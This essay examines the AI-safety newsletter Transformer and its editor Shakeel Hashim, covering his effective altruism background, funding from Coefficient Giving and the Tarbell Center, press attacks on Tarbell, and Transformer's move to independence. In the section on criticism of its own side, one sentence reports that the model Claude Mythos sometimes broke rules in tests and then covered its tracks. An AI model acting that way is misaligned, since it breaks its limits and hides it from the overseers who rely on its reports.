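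In the launch post, Hashim said that Transformer was "unashamedly opinionated", much like his former employer, The Economist, and that he did not believe in hiding his opinions for the sake of "objectivity". He did not say that he had learned to mix news and opinion at The Economist.

Any influence of The Economist on Transformer's layout can only be inferred. Like Transformer, The Economist's weekly edition begins with short news summaries and goes on to argued editorials, though Hashim, unlike The Economist's writers, signs his. But many political newsletters open with a few bullet points and a main item, and Hashim had produced newsletters at Protocol before he joined The Economist. He told Filan that he wanted a digest as complete and as quick to read as possible, because newsletters from media organisations mostly promoted their own articles and others covered only one part of the field.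 That aim would explain the format without any influence from The Economist.

Transformer's staff list shows the connection with Protocol. Condliffe was Protocol's executive editor, and *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter* (Roush, 2026) lists it among the places that had published Irwin. It would be a guess to say that Hashim hired either of them because of Protocol. It closed in 2022, so its former journalists were spread across the technology press, and Condliffe had also edited at The New York Times. The advertisement for a head of audience describes much the same work as Hashim's old job as Protocol's growth manager, but most publications that want to grow need someone to do that work.

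Effective altruism (EA) was probably the largest influence on Hashim's choice of subject. He was already working largely on AI at CEA by June 2023, and the launch post described Transformer as "focused on AI safety". If the private digest had run for a year before the launch, it began in the spring or summer of 2023, when he was still at CEA or had only just left. He also said at the launch that he had advised many AI safety organisations on communications. EA's influence on the choice is an inference, since he has not mentioned it in these accounts of why he started Transformer.

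AI had become one of the biggest stories in the world, and Hashim noted that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal all had reporters covering it. That explains why a journalist would pick AI, but not as well why he would build a publication around transformative AI, which he thought most journalists dismissed. People in EA often take an uncertain danger seriously because so much is at stake, though researchers such as Hinton and Bengio reached similar worries about AI without the movement. Transformer's range is also wider than EA's usual concerns. It has covered chip smuggling and the environmental costs of data centres, and the first article in its opinion section was by Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar, who are not on its staff.

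His time as a press officer may lie behind the rule about "a source familiar", since press officers know how useful it is for an organisation to get its version into print anonymously. The right of reply also fits his experience in January 2023, when he condemned the Future of Life Institute before it had published its account and later apologised. Both links are inferences, and ordinary newsroom practice could explain either rule. British journalists routinely ask the people they criticise for a response, partly to protect themselves against libel claims. The New York Times restricted quote approval in 2012, and The Verge, a technology site, tightened its rules on anonymous briefings by company press officers in 2021. An editor with no public relations experience could have copied most of Transformer's rules from these outlets.

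## Do Hashim's past and Transformer's funding affect how far it is trusted?

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also gave heavily to the charity that housed CEA when Hashim worked there. Coefficient Giving manages the donations of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Tarbell Center, which published Transformer until October 2026, had other donors from the same circles. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which gave in 2024, the year after Hashim criticised it in public. It also lists the foundation of the economist Robert Shiller and his wife, Virginia. These ties don't make an article wrong, but they give a reader who disagrees with EA about AI an obvious reason to be careful.

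### The rules on money

Transformer says its funders have no part in choosing stories and do not review or influence them. It promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It takes no advertising or sponsorship, and it pays its own travel costs when it covers a company's event. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, though they may hold broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly and must disclose the conflict when writing about its competitors.

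These rules deal better with AI companies than with the AI safety movement. For staff, they require disclosure only of romantic and financial relationships, and expressly exclude friendships. They do not mention former employers, so Hashim could write about CEA, or about an organisation he once advised, without disclosing the connection. They also do not mention the many AI policy organisations that share a funder with Transformer. Transformer could easily add a sentence about CEA to an article on effective altruism, though in a field this small, disclosing every shared donor or old acquaintance would soon take up more room than the news.

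### How Hashim describes his past

Hashim has disclosed the CEA job publicly, though not in every biography. Transformer's About page lists it after his jobs in journalism, and his EA Forum biography listed it before The Economist. His Bluesky profile mentions EA communications. His short biography on Substack, which hosts Transformer, and the one Tarbell used for fundraising name only The Economist among his past employers, and his X profile mentions only his work in journalism.

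Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain why Hashim's biography leaves out CEA, since the managing editor, Jasper Jackson, fits three former employers into his own short biography. It is natural for an editor to list editing jobs, but Hashim was at CEA for longer than he was at The Economist. The omission probably does him more harm than good, because a critic can accuse him of concealing a job he discloses elsewhere.

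### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The argument over who pays for AI journalism became public in late 2025 because of an NBC News article that wasn't about Hashim. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) covered subpoenas that at least seven of OpenAI's nonprofit critics had received during the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits thought the subpoenas were overly broad and meant to intimidate them.

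Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor, that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI had a point, because readers can't allow for a connection that nobody mentions. The omission also made it easy for the company to change the subject from its subpoenas to the reporter's salary. Transformer's own rule might not have required disclosure either, since it covers "our funders" without making clear whether that includes Tarbell's donors.

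The conservative Washington Examiner published *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* in November, after NBC had added its disclosure. It put the gifts to Tarbell from the institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at between $100,000 and $1m each. The Examiner also went through articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Many of the stories were about harms, such as deepfakes, cheating, data centres' energy use, and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders.

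The review had no comparison group. Reporters with no connection to Tarbell also write about all these topics, and cheating and energy use are not particularly distinctive EA worries. The Examiner itself noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which could explain much of the pattern without any donor influence. Its point about newsroom jobs was stronger. NBC announced major layoffs in October, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary Tarbell was paying. A subsidy like that can change how much a newsroom writes about AI even if its editors keep complete control of the articles.

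Tani's argument was more careful. The fellows had produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and they worked under their host newsrooms' editors. But with trust in the media at a record low, Tani thought editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological view of the subject. Semafor itself had taken on a fellow that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

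Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that the fellows and their newsrooms had total autonomy. He found it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the grantmaker had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal, like Hashim, has moved between newsrooms and this group of funders. She had been executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows.

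Tani named neither Hashim nor Transformer, and the argument fits Transformer only in part. A fellow at NBC answers to editors who do not work for Tarbell. Hashim edited Transformer while he was on Tarbell's leadership team, so Transformer had no editor independent of its publisher. That made it odd for Transformer to say that its work did not reflect Tarbell's views. But Transformer names its main funder and states its views openly, while NBC's readers had no reason to suspect that someone else was paying the reporter.

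### The attacks of 2026

Criticism of Tarbell grew cruder the following year. The New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) alleged that EA had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms. The total apparently includes people on programmes run by the Pulitzer Center and the Omidyar Network, as well as Tarbell's. The Post also claimed that the journalists frequently endorse Anthropic, but gave no example.

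Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who supports EA, replied to the Post almost line by line in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*. The reply showed that the Post had got basic things wrong, for instance by describing the movement as hostile to foreign aid. It was less thorough on the funding of journalists. The blogger accepted the facts, pointed out that they were already public, and saw nothing sinister in people paying for reporting on a subject they consider important. That answers a charge of conspiracy well, but it leaves open whether the money biases the coverage.

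The Post also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, and Tarbell has been careful about that association. In September 2026 the Tarbell Center returned all $28,650 it had raised through the fundraising site Manifund, because the site had hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried who had pleaded guilty to fraud. The same month, in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI.

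The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* contains a good deal of abuse, but also the best argument against Tarbell. Tarbell's judges decide which proposals deserve money, and its staff decide when the judges disagree. The Dossier argues that someone who can choose the reporters never needs to change what they write.

The Post and The Dossier do not mention Hashim or Transformer, and neither did the Examiner in 2025. Hashim does not seem to have replied to them publicly. These outlets may have left Transformer out because it is small, or because there is little to expose in a publication that declares its opinions.

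### Interference and selection

In *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Crosson has described two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell also names every donor who gives more than $10,000. Arrangements like these are meant to stop donors from ordering or killing a story, and none of the critics gives an example of a donor doing either.

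They don't resolve The Dossier's objection, because a grantmaker that thinks advanced AI may be close and dangerous can fund an editor who already agrees and leave him entirely alone. Hashim fits this description, since he was working on AI safety before Transformer existed. The funding is unlikely to have changed his views, but it gave someone who held them a newsroom.

The same kind of selection applies to less senior roles. In April 2026, Transformer advertised for a head of audience who was "driven by" its mission and took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The Tarbell Center has advertised its fellowships on the EA Forum, although it says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, not their ideology.

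Tarbell's fundraisers and Hashim also agreed about which stories mattered. In 2025 the Tarbell Center told potential donors that advanced AI could arrive in five to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism or systems that escape human control. It wanted journalists to expose corporate lobbying, and its two examples were SB 1047 and the super PAC Leading the Future. Hashim has written about both at length. The dates suggest that Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, was more likely raising money on the strength of stories like his than telling him what to cover. He covered SB 1047 in 2024 and, as he and Irwin recall, Leading the Future in August 2025, while Tarbell last updated its appeal that September.

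Commercial owners also appoint editors who suit them, and regular readers learn to allow for a newspaper's politics, as Transformer's readers can. Anyone can check the figures it takes from lobbying records and election filings. Readers have more reason to be cautious about which lobby it chooses to investigate, and someone who read nothing else would probably see the case for regulation more often than the case against it.

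### Criticism of its own side

Transformer publishes articles that people close to its funders might dislike, which is hard to reconcile with the Post's claim about endorsements. Tani says Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, and *The cyberpocalypse is here* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) links to two articles critical of that company from a single week in October. In one, Hashim argued that a weak draft bill from Anthropic undermined its claim to put safety first. In the other, Chris Stokel-Walker investigated whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would help design a campaign to influence an election. In April, Celia Ford had reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos, sometimes broke rules in tests and then covered its tracks.

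Transformer's criticism of Anthropic is weaker evidence of independence from the AI safety movement, because many of the movement's members were furious about the same bill. Transformer criticised Anthropic for doing too little about safety, as one would expect from a publication with its views.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* is a better test. It criticised pro-regulation groups for raising money through a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. It also credited their main opponent, Leading the Future, with disclosing every donor to its super PAC, although Leading the Future funds a secretive nonprofit of its own. Hashim had complained in 2024 that a critic of SB 1047 had not disclosed an investor, so Transformer was at least applying the same standard to people it tends to agree with. But the article is about the groups' methods, not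 their beliefs. An investigation of Coefficient Giving, or a sustained argument that transformative AI is far off, would be stronger evidence.

### Readers and citations

In September 2025, Tarbell reported that Transformer had more than 6,000 subscribers and hoped to reach over 40,000. By April 2026 it had 11,000. Some of that growth may have come from paid promotion, since the job advertisement that gave this figure also mentioned "ongoing LinkedIn campaigns" to attract readers. In October 2026, Hashim and colleagues gave no total but said subscribers included staff across Congress, the executive branch and the leading AI companies.

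They also claimed regular citations in The New York Times, The New Yorker and The Washington Post. Tarbell had earlier named the Financial Times, Politico, Semafor and The Times of London too. Neither gave links or dates, so the claims are hard to check. Hashim and colleagues also mention his September 2026 article in The Guardian attacking Trump's AI policy, which is easier to verify. It is better evidence of standing than a citation, because a newspaper may cite Transformer for one useful fact, whereas The Guardian's editors chose to publish his opinion. However, The Guardian has hosted Tarbell fellows, so it already knew the organisation.

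Transformer's reputation within AI safety is clearly good. On Tarbell's fundraising page, one commenter, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, called the newsletter "a critical epistemic infrastructure for the community". Its standing with opponents of regulation is much harder to judge, because a subscriber in Congress might read it every week to learn what the AI safety movement is thinking and still distrust it.

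### Leaving Tarbell

On 23 October 2026 Hashim and colleagues told readers that Transformer was leaving Tarbell to become an independent organisation. They thanked Tarbell for incubating it and presented the move as part of Transformer's growth, with "ambitious" plans for 2027 and 2028 that they did not describe. They did not mention any disagreement with Tarbell or the criticism of it. They also asked foundations and philanthropists interested in funding Transformer to get in touch.

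Tarbell's own plans may have been part of the reason. Less than three weeks earlier, Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, had reported that Tarbell would start making large grants to newsrooms. The first were $480,000 for an NPR video podcast and $250,000 for an NPR desk covering AI, politics and money. Abu-Fadel lists the leading AI companies and their political influence among Tarbell's priorities for the fund, and these are Transformer's main subjects. It would be awkward for Tarbell to fund other newsrooms covering these subjects while publishing Transformer itself. Hashim and colleagues do not give this as a reason, so it remains a guess.

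After the separation, Hashim should no longer help run his own publisher. Tarbell's donors will also stop backing Transformer, unless they decide to give to it directly. Coefficient Giving's position may not change, since the announcement doesn't mention its future funding.

Independence could make the funding problem worse in one respect, because an editor who has to court donors himself has more reason to worry about offending them. Tarbell, despite its overlaps with Transformer, could raise money on Hashim's behalf, whereas the announcement asked potential funders to write to him at his own address. Transformer could put someone else in charge of fundraising when it rewrites its ethics page, which it will have to do anyway because the current one describes Tarbell as its publisher. Finding a large funder with no connection to EA would probably improve Transformer's reputation more than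 its legal separation from Tarbell.
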